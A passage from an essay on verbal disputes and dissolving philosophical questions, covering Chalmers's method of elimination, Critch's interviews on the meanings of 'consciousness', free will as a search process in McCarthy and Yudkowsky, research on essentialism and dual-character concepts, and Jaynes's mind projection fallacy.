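Suppose two doctors argue about whether one patient's recovery is "evidence" that a drug works. If they stop using the word, they may agree that the recovery was slightly more likely if the drug works than if it doesn't, and that one recovery is far too little to justify prescribing the drug. If so, they didn't disagree about the patient.

The same essay applies the procedure to one person's thinking. A student who goes to "school" to get an "education" might, without those words, describe sitting among bored teenagers, listening to familiar material and forgetting it after the exam. The student can then ask whether they are learning anything, a question that "getting an education" had seemed to answer. Skill at Hasbro's game Taboo doesn't help here, because a player can get a teammate to guess "baseball" by saying "It's what the Yankees play" without picturing anything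 that happens on the field.

Yudkowsky's description of school isn't neutral, though. He calls a degree a piece of paper with some writing on it, leaving out that employers treat it as a reason to hire someone. A student who enjoys the course could give an equally concrete account of what they have learned. When people can't use a word, they have to choose which details to mention, and in an argument the other side should have a chance to add some.

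### Chalmers's method of elimination

Philosophers have a more careful version of the procedure, which Chalmers calls the method of elimination in his 2011 paper on verbal disputes. Suppose two people disagree about a sentence S, and someone suspects that a term T in S is causing the disagreement.

1. They bar T.
2. They look for a sentence S′, in the remaining vocabulary, about which they still disagree for reasons other than language. The disagreement about S′ must also be part of the disagreement about S.
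3. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a real dispute close by. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was wholly verbal, with an exception for words that have no replacement.

Roughly, a dispute over a sentence S′ is part of a dispute over another sentence S if reasonable people who both came to accept S′ would then both accept S, and if they both came to reject S′ they would both reject S. The two sentences don't have to mean the same thing. In a murder case, for example, people who can no longer say "murderer" can still disagree about whether the accused stabbed the victim, so their dispute was about more than a word.

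By contrast, once astronomers bar the word "planet", they agree that Pluto orbits the Sun, is round, and shares its part of the solar system with many other icy bodies, and it is hard to find anything about Pluto that they still dispute. They might have a real disagreement about whether scientific terms should follow tradition, but it affects Pluto's status only through the question of what "planet" should mean. Chalmers excludes disagreements of this kind from the second step. He thinks the astronomers were really debating how people should use the word, given its place in science and culture. That question is worth asking, but astronomical observations could not help answer it.

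A dispute can be verbal even when the disputed word has one correct meaning and one side is wrong. Chalmers distinguishes narrowly verbal disputes from broadly verbal ones. In a narrowly verbal dispute, two people use the same sentence to express different propositions. One asserts the first proposition, the other denies the second, and both would agree that the first is true and the second false. James's squirrel looks like such a case. But suppose both people mean by "go round" whatever their community means by it, and the community has only one meaning. Then they disagree about the same proposition, and one of them is wrong. Their argument is still just as pointless, because they agree about how the man and the squirrel moved and disagree only about English. Chalmers calls this dispute broadly verbal, and he uses "verbal dispute" in this wider sense.

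In 2006, for example, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Someone who intends to use the word as astronomers do, but still calls Pluto a planet, is mistaken about the word. They learn nothing new about Pluto when they are corrected.

### The same question for different people

Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it and what else they agree about. Two people who agree on how a man and a squirrel moved can disagree only verbally about whether the man went round the squirrel. But if they agree that he went round some animal and one of them thinks it was a mouse, their dispute about whether he went round the squirrel is factual.

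Free will is Chalmers's main example. A compatibilist holds that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do, and an incompatibilist denies this. If they stop using the term "free will", they may still disagree about whether people in such a world could be morally responsible for their actions. Their dispute is then real, unless they also mean different things by "morally responsible". Or they may agree that such people could be responsible to some degree, but not to the higher degree that would justify punishing them simply because they deserve it. In that case they disagree only about how much responsibility "free will" requires.

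Chalmers suggests that some philosophers' disputes about free will may be substantive and others largely verbal. P. F. Strawson and his son Galen may really disagree about moral responsibility. J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may largely agree about it, although Smart was a compatibilist and Pereboom is not. The main issue between John Fischer and Peter van Inwagen may be whether a person could have done otherwise. A critic who calls the whole debate about free will verbal, or insists that none of it is, is probably overgeneralizing.

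Yudkowsky's stricter rule would hide part of this. He bars "responsible" along with "free will". Chalmers keeps "responsible" at first to see whether the two sides disagree about it, and bars it later if necessary. Barring one word at a time is slower, but it shows which word the disagreement depends on.

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers has a shortcut he calls the subscript gambit. If one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices, they call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and stop using "freedom". They can then ask whether responsibility requires freedom₂, or whether freedom₁ is what people really value. If they agree on all such questions, their dispute was verbal.

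Yudkowsky forbids new labels, but in his story Barry ends the argument by coining "alberzle" and "bargulum". New labels are enough to stop two people from confusing each other's meanings. They are less useful to someone trying to rethink something familiar, because a new label for "education" would bring back all the old assumptions.

People may still want to know which of the two is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that once they agree on everything else about freedom₁ and freedom₂, the only question left is about usage or the ordinary concept, which linguists or psychologists can investigate. He tests this by imagining that something important depends on the answer. If a prize paid out only if the man went round the squirrel, the judges could settle the matter by finding out how people use "go round". Normally nobody would care about a dispute over the exact position of a particle either,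 but if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on it, studying how people use words would not help.

### Words with no replacement

If a language had only one moral word, "good", speakers who barred it could no longer state any moral disagreement, but it wouldn't follow that all their moral disagreements had been about language. Chalmers calls running out of words in this way vocabulary exhaustion. He thinks it can happen even in English, with its far larger vocabulary, for a few very basic concepts.

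A follower of Kant judges acts by whether they respect certain duties, and a consequentialist judges them by their results, so they disagree about which acts are right. Without the word "right", they can still disagree about which acts people ought to perform, but "ought" is close to a synonym. If they bar every moral word, they may agree on everything they can still say about an act, including its motive and its effects. By the method's third step, their dispute would then be verbal, but Chalmers thinks it plainly might not be. He says that such a dispute has reached bedrock, and he uses the term "bedrock concept" for a concept when disputes about it can't be restated in more basic terms.

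"Conscious" is another possible bedrock term. Two people who disagree about whether mice are conscious can ask instead whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but these are nearly the same question. If they avoid those phrases too, they may agree about everything in the mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether it feels anything. Chalmers also lists "exist" and some notions of space, time and natural law as possibilities.

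Anyone who didn't want to give up a favourite word could use the excuse that it is bedrock, meaning too basic to be replaced by simpler terms. Chalmers says this excuse is rarely valid. If two people agree on every fact about an object that they can state without "car" or its synonyms, arguing about whether it is a car won't tell them anything new. He thinks the same is true of "physicalism", the doctrine that everything is physical, even though a philosopher attached to one definition could insist that the word is bedrock.

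He has no foolproof way to tell bedrock from stubbornness, but he names several kinds of evidence. A bedrock concept should turn up often when people analyse other concepts, and should itself be hard to analyse. A determined search should find no simpler disagreement underlying the dispute. Philosophers can also use open-question arguments. Someone who knows that an act maximises happiness can still sensibly ask whether it is right, which suggests that "right" does not just mean "maximises happiness". All of this evidence is fallible. People may not have found the simpler disagreement yet, and a question can seem open when it isn't, as when someone who knows everything about Pluto's orbit and shape still wonders whether it is a planet.

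The prize test is probably more useful. If two people agreed on how everyone uses "physicalism", it is hard to see what either would still want to know. But two people could agree on all the facts about a charity, and on how everyone uses "ought", and still not have settled whether to give it money. This makes "ought" a better candidate than "physicalism". Some philosophers would reply that the two people merely have different preferences and use "ought" to report them. Even then, agreeing on definitions would not resolve their conflict.

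The test gives no agreed result for consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that once people have settled what a creature can perceive, remember and report, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. Chalmers believes a further question remains. So a person has to take a side in the dispute before they can say whether it is verbal. Yudkowsky's version of the procedure tends to favour Dennett's answer. People using it must state their views in terms of observations and mechanisms, so anyone who thinks consciousness is something more has no permitted way to say so.

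### Interviews about consciousness

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, tried something like the taboo procedure on "consciousness" before 2018. Over about ten years, he talked informally with dozens of people who were interested in the subject, usually for one to three hours each. Most were academics in cognitive science, AI and mathematics. He began by asking whether they were conscious. About three people said no or weren't sure, and he left them out. He asked the others how they could tell, then asked them to focus on what they had noticed in themselves and describe it.

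When people answered with near-synonyms such as "awareness" or "experience", Critch asked them to describe the structure of the process instead, in enough detail to help him check, in principle, whether another mind had it. People often needed two to five reminders before they stopped giving synonyms.

In 2023 Critch reported 17 different answers from about thirty conversations. No answer came from more than about three people. Some people meant the ability of one part of the mind to examine another, and some meant a sense that life has a purpose. Others described pleasure and pain, being awake, or feeling that words and mental images refer to real things. Two described sensing where their limbs were, and one described the sense of balance. When Critch told people what others had said, more than 80% seemed surprised. Nearly everyone valued whatever they had described.

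From this Critch drew the idea of a conflationary alliance, a group of people united by a word that they use differently. Many people can support the claim that conscious beings deserve protection, each thinking of the process that they value in themselves. The more meanings the word has, the larger the alliance can be. Clarifying the word would split the alliance, so its members have a reason to avoid clarifying it, though Critch thinks habit may explain their reluctance as well as intention does. Such an alliance is the counterpart of a verbal dispute, because its members might no longer agree if they had to stop using the word.

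The evidence for the alliance is weaker than the evidence for the different meanings. Critch illustrates the resistance to clarification with short invented conversations. In one, a woman eating pork answers an objection about conscious pigs by saying that scientists don't agree on what consciousness is. People do talk like this, but the example doesn't show that the confusion holds the group together. When a conversation gets stuck on consciousness, Critch now suggests talking about "intrinsically valued cognition" or "formidable intelligence". The first phrase is a new label of the kind Yudkowsky warns against, and it could cover nearly all of the 17 answers.

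He acknowledged that he took few notes and reported the answers from memory, and he thinks he more easily remembered those he had heard more than once. He also said that when people had several views, he kept talking with them until they more or less settled on one. A reader objected that this turns parts of one idea into rival definitions. For example, someone asked to name the most important thing about a car might say that it gets them from one place to another, without meaning that this is all a car is.

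### Whether barring the synonyms produced the spread

A LessWrong commenter called Paradiddle raised a more serious objection, arguing that the barred words, "awareness" and "experience", are the shortest and most neutral ways to say what consciousness is. Without them, people had to guess how it works, so it is no surprise that their answers differed. Paradiddle compared asking people to describe a refrigerator without using the word or a near-synonym with asking them to describe its moving parts. Most people could manage the first, but the second would produce a wide range of poor answers, even though everyone would be talking about refrigerators. Another reader similarly argued that before anyone knew about atoms, people would have given conflicting accounts of what things are made of, though they were all talking about the same stuff.

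Critch replied that he was confident consciousness, whatever people mean by it, is a process that runs on matter, and that anyone who doubts this should also doubt his conclusion. The answers did not converge on one structure, though they could have. They were coherent and seemed to describe processes that almost certainly occur in people's minds. He found it simpler to believe that people had correctly described different things than that they had all failed to describe one elusive thing.

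Paradiddle's objection was that people can refer to something without knowing what process produces it, which is compatible with consciousness being a physical process. Critch's reply doesn't fully answer this, because an interviewee could accurately describe the sense of balance and still be wrong to think that it is what they mean by "consciousness". Critch could have asked the two people who described a sense of where their limbs are whether patients who lose that sense through nerve damage are still conscious. If they said yes, they had described how they notice their own consciousness, or what usually accompanies it, rather than what they mean by the word.

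Ordinary people give more uniform answers when they can use any words they like. Graziano and Christian, in *Consciousness* (2022), asked 202 people online to say in their own words what consciousness is. In their answers, 89% described it as something that takes in or holds content, for example by sensing, knowing or feeling. The most common word was "awareness", which 62% used. One-third mentioned choosing or controlling actions, 19% mentioned being awake, and 16% mentioned subjective experience. Most people combined several of these ideas.

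This supports Paradiddle's suspicion that Critch's instructions produced part of the spread, although an online sample of the public differs from a group of academics. The result doesn't prove that people share one meaning. Graziano and Christian note that explaining consciousness as awareness seems to replace one label with another. Their largest category is also broad enough to include many of Critch's 17 answers. If "awareness" is as ambiguous as "consciousness", people can all give that answer and still mean different things.

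Critch's assumption that consciousness is a physical process is also less common than he might have expected. In a survey reported in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), people generally considered digestion physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness. Those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to consider it non-physical. Asking such people for moving parts not only bars a word but also requires them to accept a theory they may reject. Critch's scientists and mathematicians may have minded that requirement less.

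The objection applies to the taboo procedure too. Someone in 1700 who knew no chemistry could have described water without the word, as the clear liquid that falls as rain, because everyone can observe it. Nobody can observe another person's experience in that way, so anyone who avoids the usual words for it has little left to describe except mechanisms, which people know least about.

Even the phrase that Paradiddle considered safe may hide a disagreement. Philosophers commonly say that a mental state is conscious if there is something it is like for its subject to be in it. Gottlieb (2018) argues in *Verbal Disputes in the Theory of Consciousness* that experts who accept this formula interpret it differently. Higher-order theorists such as David Rosenthal hold that a state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it. First-order theorists such as Ned Block deny this.

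Block and Rosenthal disagree, for example, about people with visual extinction, which results from damage to the brain's parietal lobe. Such a patient can report an object on either side when it appears alone, but reports only one of two objects that appear together. Block thinks the patient may still consciously experience the unreported object. Rosenthal replies that there is nothing it is like for the patient to see it. Gottlieb suggests that Rosenthal uses "what it is like" to mean how a state seems to the person, while Block uses it to mean how the person feels because of the state. If so, each is right in his own sense of the phrase, and Rosenthal could accept that a person can feel something without being aware of it, while Block could accept that a state cannot seem any way to someone who is unaware of it.

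Gottlieb also tries Chalmers's method on this dispute. He bars the word "conscious" and looks for any disagreement that remains about which animals have experiences, which brain areas matter, or whether physical science can explain experience. These questions don't separate the two camps, because higher-order theorists disagree with one another about each of them. He concludes that the dispute is verbal, but suspects that the two sides are also negotiating over how people should use "conscious", much as sports fans might argue about whether a champion racehorse is an athlete. His reading of Block has less support than his reading of Rosenthal, who says almost outright what he means by the phrase.

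His argument relies on charity, the principle that one should avoid interpreting competent speakers as making simple conceptual mistakes. Chalmers had warned in 2011 that charity is unreliable for bedrock concepts. One community might say that only humans are conscious and another that flies are too, yet both could have the same concept. If "conscious" is bedrock, Rosenthal and Block may mean the same thing by it, in which case one of them is wrong about the patient.

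## Explaining why a question feels open

Two people can stop using the word "planet", agree about Pluto's orbit, shape and mass, and still feel that one of them must be right about whether Pluto is a planet. By Chalmers's method they have nothing left to dispute, but knowing this may not remove the feeling. The leftover question, "but is it really an X?", still seems open after every property of the object is known. Yudkowsky tried to explain this feeling by working out what kind of mind would have it.

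### Two networks

*How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* returns to the factory that sorts bleggs from rubes and compares two simple neural networks that could do the sorter's job. Both have separate units for an object's colour, shape, texture, glow and the metal inside. In the first network, every unit connects to every other, so learning that an object is blue directly raises the network's estimates of other properties, such as being egg-shaped or furry. In the second, each property unit connects only to a central unit for the category. Learning that the object is blue makes the "blegg" unit more active, which then makes the units for properties such as "egg-shaped" and "furry" more active.

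A central unit reduces the number of connections the network needs. Linking *n* properties to one another takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, while linking them to a central unit takes *n*. For five properties that is 10 connections against 5, and for a hundred it is 4,950 against 100. A fully linked network may also oscillate instead of settling. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the network with a central unit is a much better candidate for something vaguely like a human brain.

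Suppose the sorter has observed every property. In the fully linked network, these observations fix the activation of every unit. In the other network, no observation directly fixes the central unit. Its activation depends on the strength of its connections, and someone could change it by adjusting those while every observation stayed the same.

The probabilities used earlier for the factory make this concrete. Suppose that colour, shape and glow are the only properties, and that the sorter has found a blue cube. The colour and the shape cancel out, so the chance that it is a blegg is 50%, which still helps to predict whether the object glows. The sorter then turns off the light, and the object doesn't glow. This happens with 10% of bleggs and 98% of rubes, so the chance of a blegg becomes

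0.10 / (0.10 + 0.98) ≈ 0.09

The sorter has now observed everything, and the 9% doesn't help predict anything. But a mind with a central unit still has the 9%, and Yudkowsky suggests that people experience this as a leftover question. A fully linked mind would feel that no question was left about the cube, or about Pluto. It wouldn't even say that the answer depends on how one defines "planet", since that remark is about how to wire the central unit.

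People don't recognise the feeling as a product of their wiring because they can't observe it. Someone who looks at a green cup sees a green cup, and doesn't think of it as a picture their visual cortex put together.

This sketch has a gap, because a central unit that has settled on a value seems to represent an answer rather than an open question. For an ordinary robin the value would be close to 100%, and nobody who has seen a robin clearly keeps wondering whether it is really a bird. The sketch works better if only intermediate or unstable values feel like open questions. Yudkowsky says that the unit "can still vary", but he doesn't say which values would feel open.

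### Explaining how

In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky holds that dissolving a question requires explaining *how* people's minds produce the confusion. Arguing *that* people are confused, or explaining *why* they are, is not enough. His deliberately bogus stories about optimistic hunter-gatherers and lost status explain only *why*.

An afterimage is a simpler case. Someone who stares at a red square for a minute and then looks at a white wall sees a bluish-green square on it. Measuring the light from the wall proves that no square is there. An evolutionary biologist might add that eyes that adjust to constant light are better at detecting changes. Neither fact explains how the square appears. It appears because the cells most sensitive to red light have become less responsive, so white light now produces a signal with too little red in it. Anyone who understands this can also predict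 that a yellow square will leave a blue afterimage.

Yudkowsky gave his readers free will as a homework exercise. He asked them for a "stack trace" of the mind, named after the list programmers use to see which steps of a program led to an error. He told them not to answer the question, reject it, offer an evolutionary story for belief in free will, or point out that the belief resembles a known bias.

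### Free will as a search

Three months later he began to give his own answer in *Thou Art Physics*. When people hear that physics determines the future, he suggests, they picture two causes, "Me" and "Physics", competing to produce one effect. If Physics determines everything, nothing is left for Me to do. The same picture underlies news reports that a brain scan has shown that your brain, rather than you, makes your decisions. Yudkowsky thinks Me belongs inside Physics. Nobody wonders whether a hand picked up the cup or merely the fingers, thumb and palm, because anyone can see that these make up the hand. But no one can picture atoms making up a person, so Me and Physics still look like competing causes.

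This accounts for the fear that physics leaves no room for choice, but not for the feeling of having several options. Yudkowsky dealt with that in *Possibility and Could-ness*, published the same month, where he compares "could" with the label "reachable" in a program that searches for a route to a goal. Such a program works roughly as follows:

1. It lists the actions open to it.
2. It marks as reachable whatever those actions would lead to.
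3. It predicts what each outcome would be like.
4. It ranks the outcomes.
5. It carries out the action with the best one.

In one chess position, a program can either take a pawn with its queen or retreat. If it takes the pawn, the opponent takes the queen. If a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9, the capture scores −8 and the retreat 0, so the program retreats. A deterministic program will retreat every time it is given this position with the same settings. It still has to represent the capture, because it can only determine that the capture loses the queen by working out the position afterwards. It can't list only the move it will make, since the purpose of the search is to find that move. But it never lists illegal moves, such as moving a pawn backwards, so it treats a move it can't make differently from one it can make but won't.

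The computer scientist Gary Drescher gave a similar example in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. An agent in a simulated world has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. It never walks towards the cliff because it works out what would happen if it did. Drescher thinks the agent really chooses, even though its program settled the outcome in advance, just as a computer really adds a list of numbers even though the total was never in doubt. He says the same of a motor in his book *Good and Real* (2006), in a passage quoted in a review by Tom Clark. The motor really exerts force even if its motion was predetermined.

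John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had connected such a search with the feeling of freedom several years before Yudkowsky. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), he writes Result(*a*, *s*) for the situation an agent expects if it does *a* in situation *s*. For two actions, the rule is

Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise

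Suppose a greedy man called John can do one thing that leaves him with two million dollars or another that leaves him with one million. The rule that a greedy person chooses the option that leaves him with more money implies that John will do the first, but applying it requires a value for both. McCarthy argues that people can observe the stage at which they have identified their options, and that the sensation of free will comes from this. At that stage, a person finds several actions marked as possible and no sign of which one will happen. "I could do either" accurately describes that state, and someone who remembers it later will say "I could have done otherwise".

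This explains why people describe their choices as open, but not why choosing feels like anything at all. McCarthy thought the chess programs of his time had this simple kind of free will but were not conscious of it.

### "I can, but I won't"

McCarthy (2000) gave "can" an exact meaning for deterministic systems, revising his 1969 work with Patrick Hayes. To find out what one part of a system can do, he disconnects its output and lets an outsider send any signals in its place. The part can produce a result if some sequence of these signals would produce it.

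One of his examples is a system with three parts. Part 2 keeps a count, which starts at 0 and never goes down. At each step it adds the number that part 1 sends, plus twice the number that part 3 sends. By the system's rules, part 1 sends 2 at the first step and part 3 sends 0, so the count goes to 2 and is never 1. If an outsider replaced part 1's first number with a 1, the count would be 1. Part 1 can therefore make the count 1, but won't. Part 3 can't, because the 2 from part 1 takes the count past 1 whatever part 3 sends.

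McCarthy recommends this notion of "can" for a robot that decides by reasoning. The robot has not yet computed what it will do, so it is right to treat as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

What a person can do depends on where one disconnects the person from the world. If an outsider could move a man's joints at will, the man could jump over a building. If the outsider controls only the nerve signals to his muscles, the man can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned how, because the right signals would keep him upright. If the outsider controls only his decisions, the man can't dial the President's secret telephone number, since he doesn't know it. McCarthy thinks people use several of these meanings of "can", sometimes in one sentence. In the last meaning in the series, which he considers superfluous, people can do only what they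 actually do.

Whether a system has free will in McCarthy's sense depends on its internal structure. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares moves has it, while one that looks up each position in a table doesn't, even if the two always play identically. Ken Thompson built such tables for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy also suggested a test for apes. An ape pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or right, and the prize bounces off six baffles towards either the ape or a rival. Each baffle can be set in two positions, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape that had practised on 32 of them could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, it would probably be predicting where the prize would go.

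### What an incompatibilist can still dispute

On one traditional compatibilist analysis, "I could have lifted my arm" means that I would have lifted it if I had chosen to. Someone who feels free in a stronger sense can accept this as one use of "could" and remain as puzzled as before. The search account adds an explanation of the feeling, which people can follow without accepting a definition of free will. It also separates deliberate acts from automatic ones. McCarthy counts weighing whether to push through thorny bushes as an exercise of free will, but not blinking when something flies at one's eye.

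Yudkowsky goes further than most compatibilists by arguing that control *requires* determinism, at least in the parts of the world that someone controls, because plans would have no reliable effect amid chaos. One reader of *Thou Art Physics* replied that we might be complex machines with some real randomness in them, and feel free for that reason. The search account does not rule this out, since a machine that used a little randomness to generate or choose between options would also mark several of them as reachable.

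Most incompatibilists who accept determinism could agree with every step of the search and still deny that anyone is free. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argues roughly as follows. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together settle what everyone does. Nobody has any choice about either, so nobody has any choice about what they do. A move can be reachable in a program's model of the game even though the past and the laws guarantee that the program won't make it, so reachability in the model doesn't answer van Inwagen's argument.

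Drescher's talk contains a reply, though he doesn't direct it at van Inwagen. He says a state of the universe has property P if the laws of physics imply that his right hand will be up exactly a billion years later. If he wants the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he need only raise his hand now. Raising it doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but he claims as much choice about P as about his hand. In effect, he rejects the claim that people have no choice about the distant past. An incompatibilist will probably answer that this sense of "choice" is too weak to be worth having, since it extends to the distant past. Drescher concedes that a convincing case would need a theory of what "would be the case if" means in such reasoning, and the talk doesn't provide one.

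The search account's other gap is responsibility. A chess program goes through all five steps, and nobody thinks it deserves blame for a bad move. McCarthy leaves praise and blame out of both papers, saying that they need more structure than his theory has. His kind of freedom still matters. He remarks that East Germany deprived its citizens of choices, though not of the free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics. But some of the philosophers Chalmers discusses use "free will" to mean whatever would make punishment deserved. The search account explains why people feel they have options, but not whether they have free will in that sense.

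### Evidence from children

The search account at least describes a procedure that real programs carry out, while the network with a central unit is only a metaphor. Psychologists have studied how people treat category membership, but they did not design the studies described below to test Yudkowsky's network.

Research on essentialism offers the closest match. In *Childhood Essentialism*, Gelman (2025) uses the term for the intuitive belief that certain categories, such as tigers or gold, have an underlying reality beyond how their members look. By age 4 or 5, children say that a porcupine altered to look like a cactus is still a porcupine. They expect a rabbit raised by monkeys to prefer carrots to bananas. They also say that a character from far away and all his friends are wrong to call a cat and a dog the same kind of animal.

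The essence in such beliefs is a placeholder. People assume that something makes a tiger a tiger, even if they have no idea what. This placeholder resembles a central unit that corresponds to no particular property. Gelman thinks the basic assumption is that categories are real in the way individuals are, so the category "dogs" exists independently of people just as a particular dog does. Someone who assumes this will naturally think "is it really a dog?" has an answer even when nobody can say what would settle it.

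But people don't treat all categories this way. If a central unit were enough, one might expect a leftover question about anything with a name. By the age of 3 or 4, children already treat the boundaries between animals as stricter than those between artifacts, and Gelman takes this selectiveness as evidence against the theory that essentialism simply follows from naming things. Adults also distinguish between the two. In *Domain differences in absolute judgments of category membership*, 42 adults judged 293 animals and artifacts. They were more likely to say that an animal definitely was or definitely wasn't a member of a category than to say so of an artifact, even at nearly equal levels of typicality. Ahn, Taylor and colleagues, in *Causal essentialism in kinds*, found that belief in an essence that causes the visible features is weaker for categories based on arbitrary criteria. People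 might therefore feel less strongly that a question is left over about bleggs than about Pluto.

Treating a category as meaningful also doesn't always lead people to believe in an essence. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, taught 240 American children aged 4 to 9 about an invented social group, using general statements of the form "Boys like blue". Children of all ages concluded that the group's traits were not accidental. The 4- and 5-year-olds attributed the traits to upbringing, while older children chose between upbringing and an essence depending on whether the traits were cultural or biological. A central unit could explain why the children expected the traits to go together, but not what they thought caused them.

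Gelman's own theory suggests a different source for the leftover question. She argues that essentialism arises when several general habits of mind coincide, including looking for causes, distinguishing appearance from reality, and deferring to experts. These habits are usually useful. For example, a legless lizard looks like a snake, and someone who asks whether it really is one may learn something new about it. In ordinary life nobody knows all of an object's properties, so "but is it really?" is nearly always a sensible question. Even without a central unit, people might keep asking it about a blegg out of habit, or because they don't quite believe that nothing about it is hidden.

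To test the two explanations against each other, researchers could give people a complete list of an invented object's properties, check that they believed it was complete, and see whether the question still felt open. If it didn't, hidden properties would be the better explanation. If it did, but mainly for objects with a mixture of properties, that would favour the central-unit explanation.

### "True" scientists and artists

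Sometimes people know the relevant facts but still hesitate. In 2013, Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman asked people about a character named George, who runs experiments and analyses data for a company but doesn't care at all about finding the right answers. Participants rated two statements on a seven-point scale: that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one.

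On average, people rated both statements just above the midpoint for words like "scientist". For words like "pharmacist", they agreed with the first and rejected the second, even when the pharmacist cared only about the pay. They did the reverse for a zoo animal with a zebra's stripes and a donkey's DNA. Knobe, Prasada and Newman concluded that "scientist" expresses a dual-character concept, which has two criteria for membership: a set of concrete features, such as doing experiments, and a value that those features usually serve, here the pursuit of knowledge.

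If so, "is George really a scientist?" feels open because two criteria disagree, not because a fact about George is missing. Yudkowsky's network has a single central unit that adds up all the evidence, so it doesn't represent this kind of conflict well. Knobe's later manuscript, *In a Deeper Sense*, adds cases that don't depend on a category's values, such as when something acquired its status illegitimately. For example, one might say that a candidate who rigged the vote is not really the president.

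Phillips and Plunkett (2023), in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?*, doubt that a special kind of concept is responsible. They reproduced the original pattern, then produced it with words that were not supposed to show it. One new story was about a translator whose table of contents lists the wrong sections and page numbers. Across such stories, participants' agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 55 that there is a sense in which the word applies and 62 that it doesn't truly apply. In a second study, the pattern disappeared for words that were supposed to show it. For example, participants had little doubt that Darryl, a quarrelsome soldier with a poor sense of direction, is a soldier.

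In their third study, Phillips and Plunkett kept the original descriptions and changed only the conversation around them. Greg, for instance, paints pictures purely for money, following whatever is in fashion. In one version, artists gossiping at a café wonder whether he counts as an artist. In the other, tax lawyers have to decide whether to send him to the colleague who handles artists' taxes. The facts about Greg are the same, but the two groups want to use the answer for different things. Phillips and Plunkett report that such changes of setting can make the double pattern appear or disappear. This fits Yudkowsky's idea of a disguised query rather well, because the lawyers need to know only how Greg earns his living, but it fits the idea of a fixed central unit less well.

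The leftover questions about the lizard, George and Pluto may therefore have different causes, and a central unit probably does not explain all of them.

### When the explanation becomes a slogan

The phrase "how an algorithm feels from inside" caught on at LessWrong as a template for explanations. *How some algorithms feel from inside* opens by explaining a belief in essences as the feeling of sorting things into classes, free will as the feeling of selecting an action, and self-esteem as the feeling of working out one's status. Readers then supplied dozens more examples. They suggested that depression is how a major change of strategy feels, or a strategy of caution, or broken hardware. One reader proposed that happiness is how an increase in expected reproductive success feels, then admitted that this isn't an algorithm. Another said that obsessive-compulsive disorder is how a sorting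 algorithm feels. When someone described memorising without understanding as how a giant look-up table feels, a reader objected that this seemed more like a metaphor, and that the exercise was supposed to be literal.

The three accounts of depression show how little is needed to fit the template. Each sounds about as good as the others, and none includes steps that would lead to loss of appetite or sleepless nights. "An algorithm does it" is a mysterious answer, like "it is emergent". Everything a brain does involves some process, so the phrase fits any feeling and can't be used to predict a particular one. It can also work as a semantic stopsign. A reader of *Thou Art Physics* complained that Yudkowsky was using "wrong question" as a stop word instead of saying whether people have free will. Another defended him by imagining people who believe that a turtle holds up a flat Earth and ask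 what holds up the turtle. Their question disappears once they understand the Earth better, so they don't need the name of another turtle. The defence is fair when someone supplies that understanding, as astronomers did. Yudkowsky guessed that at least a fifth of a skilled rationalist's effectiveness comes from not stopping too early.

"Free will is how an action-chooser feels from inside" is the best of the slogans because it is backed by a worked-out account. But it leaves out the step that explains why a choice feels open, which is marking several actions as reachable before choosing one. A table of chess endings is also an action-chooser, and it works without this step. It returns the best move for every position it covers and never represents a move it won't make.

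## Mistaking a fact about the observer for a fact about the object

The feeling that Pluto must either be a planet or not be one comes from the observer, though it seems to be about Pluto. In *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989), the American physicist E. T. Jaynes called this kind of error the mind projection fallacy, which means treating a feature of one's own knowledge or viewpoint as a property of the object. He compared it to a film projector, which makes marks on a tiny strip of film look like real objects moving across a large screen.

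A year later, in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), he described two forms of the error. In one, people mistake a product of their own minds for something in nature, as when early people who knew no physics invented gods to control the weather. A passage from his last book, quoted on the website Bayesian Programming, extends this to "thoughts and sensations". For example, someone might find that coriander tastes of soap and conclude that people who enjoy it must like soap. In the other form, people mistake their own ignorance for indecision in nature. A face-down card is already an ace or not, even though nobody at the table knows which.

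Jaynes had felt uneasy about such arguments for some forty years before he found a name for the fallacy, and then he saw it everywhere. As an undergraduate, he had heard one example, the argument that certain particles behave unusually because we can't tell them apart. He was right that this is a bad argument, since our ability to tell particles apart has no influence on them. But its conclusion is true. If two ordinary balls land at random in two boxes, they share a box half the time. Two identical bosons, such as photons, would do so two-thirds of the time under comparable conditions, whether or not anyone tried to tell them apart. Finding the fallacy in an argument therefore discredits the argument, but we still have to check its conclusion.

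### Words with a hidden second place

Many projections of the first kind come from words that leave something out. In *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, Yudkowsky discusses old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. He imagines an artist, Fred, who defends them by saying that the monster isn't stupid and can see that human women have soft skin instead of slimy scales. Fred treats attractiveness as a function of one thing, the woman, when it is a function of two:

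Attractiveness: (admirer, entity) → a number

Whether someone is attractive has a definite answer once we specify the admirer. "Attractive to Fred" is a one-place function, and a monster that studied Fred could learn to predict its values. Fred's mistake is to use his own function to predict what the monster will do.

"Complex" also has a hidden second place. A standard measure of the complexity of a string of symbols *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it, written *K*. This length depends on the programming language *L*:

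K_L(x) = the length of the shortest program in L that prints x

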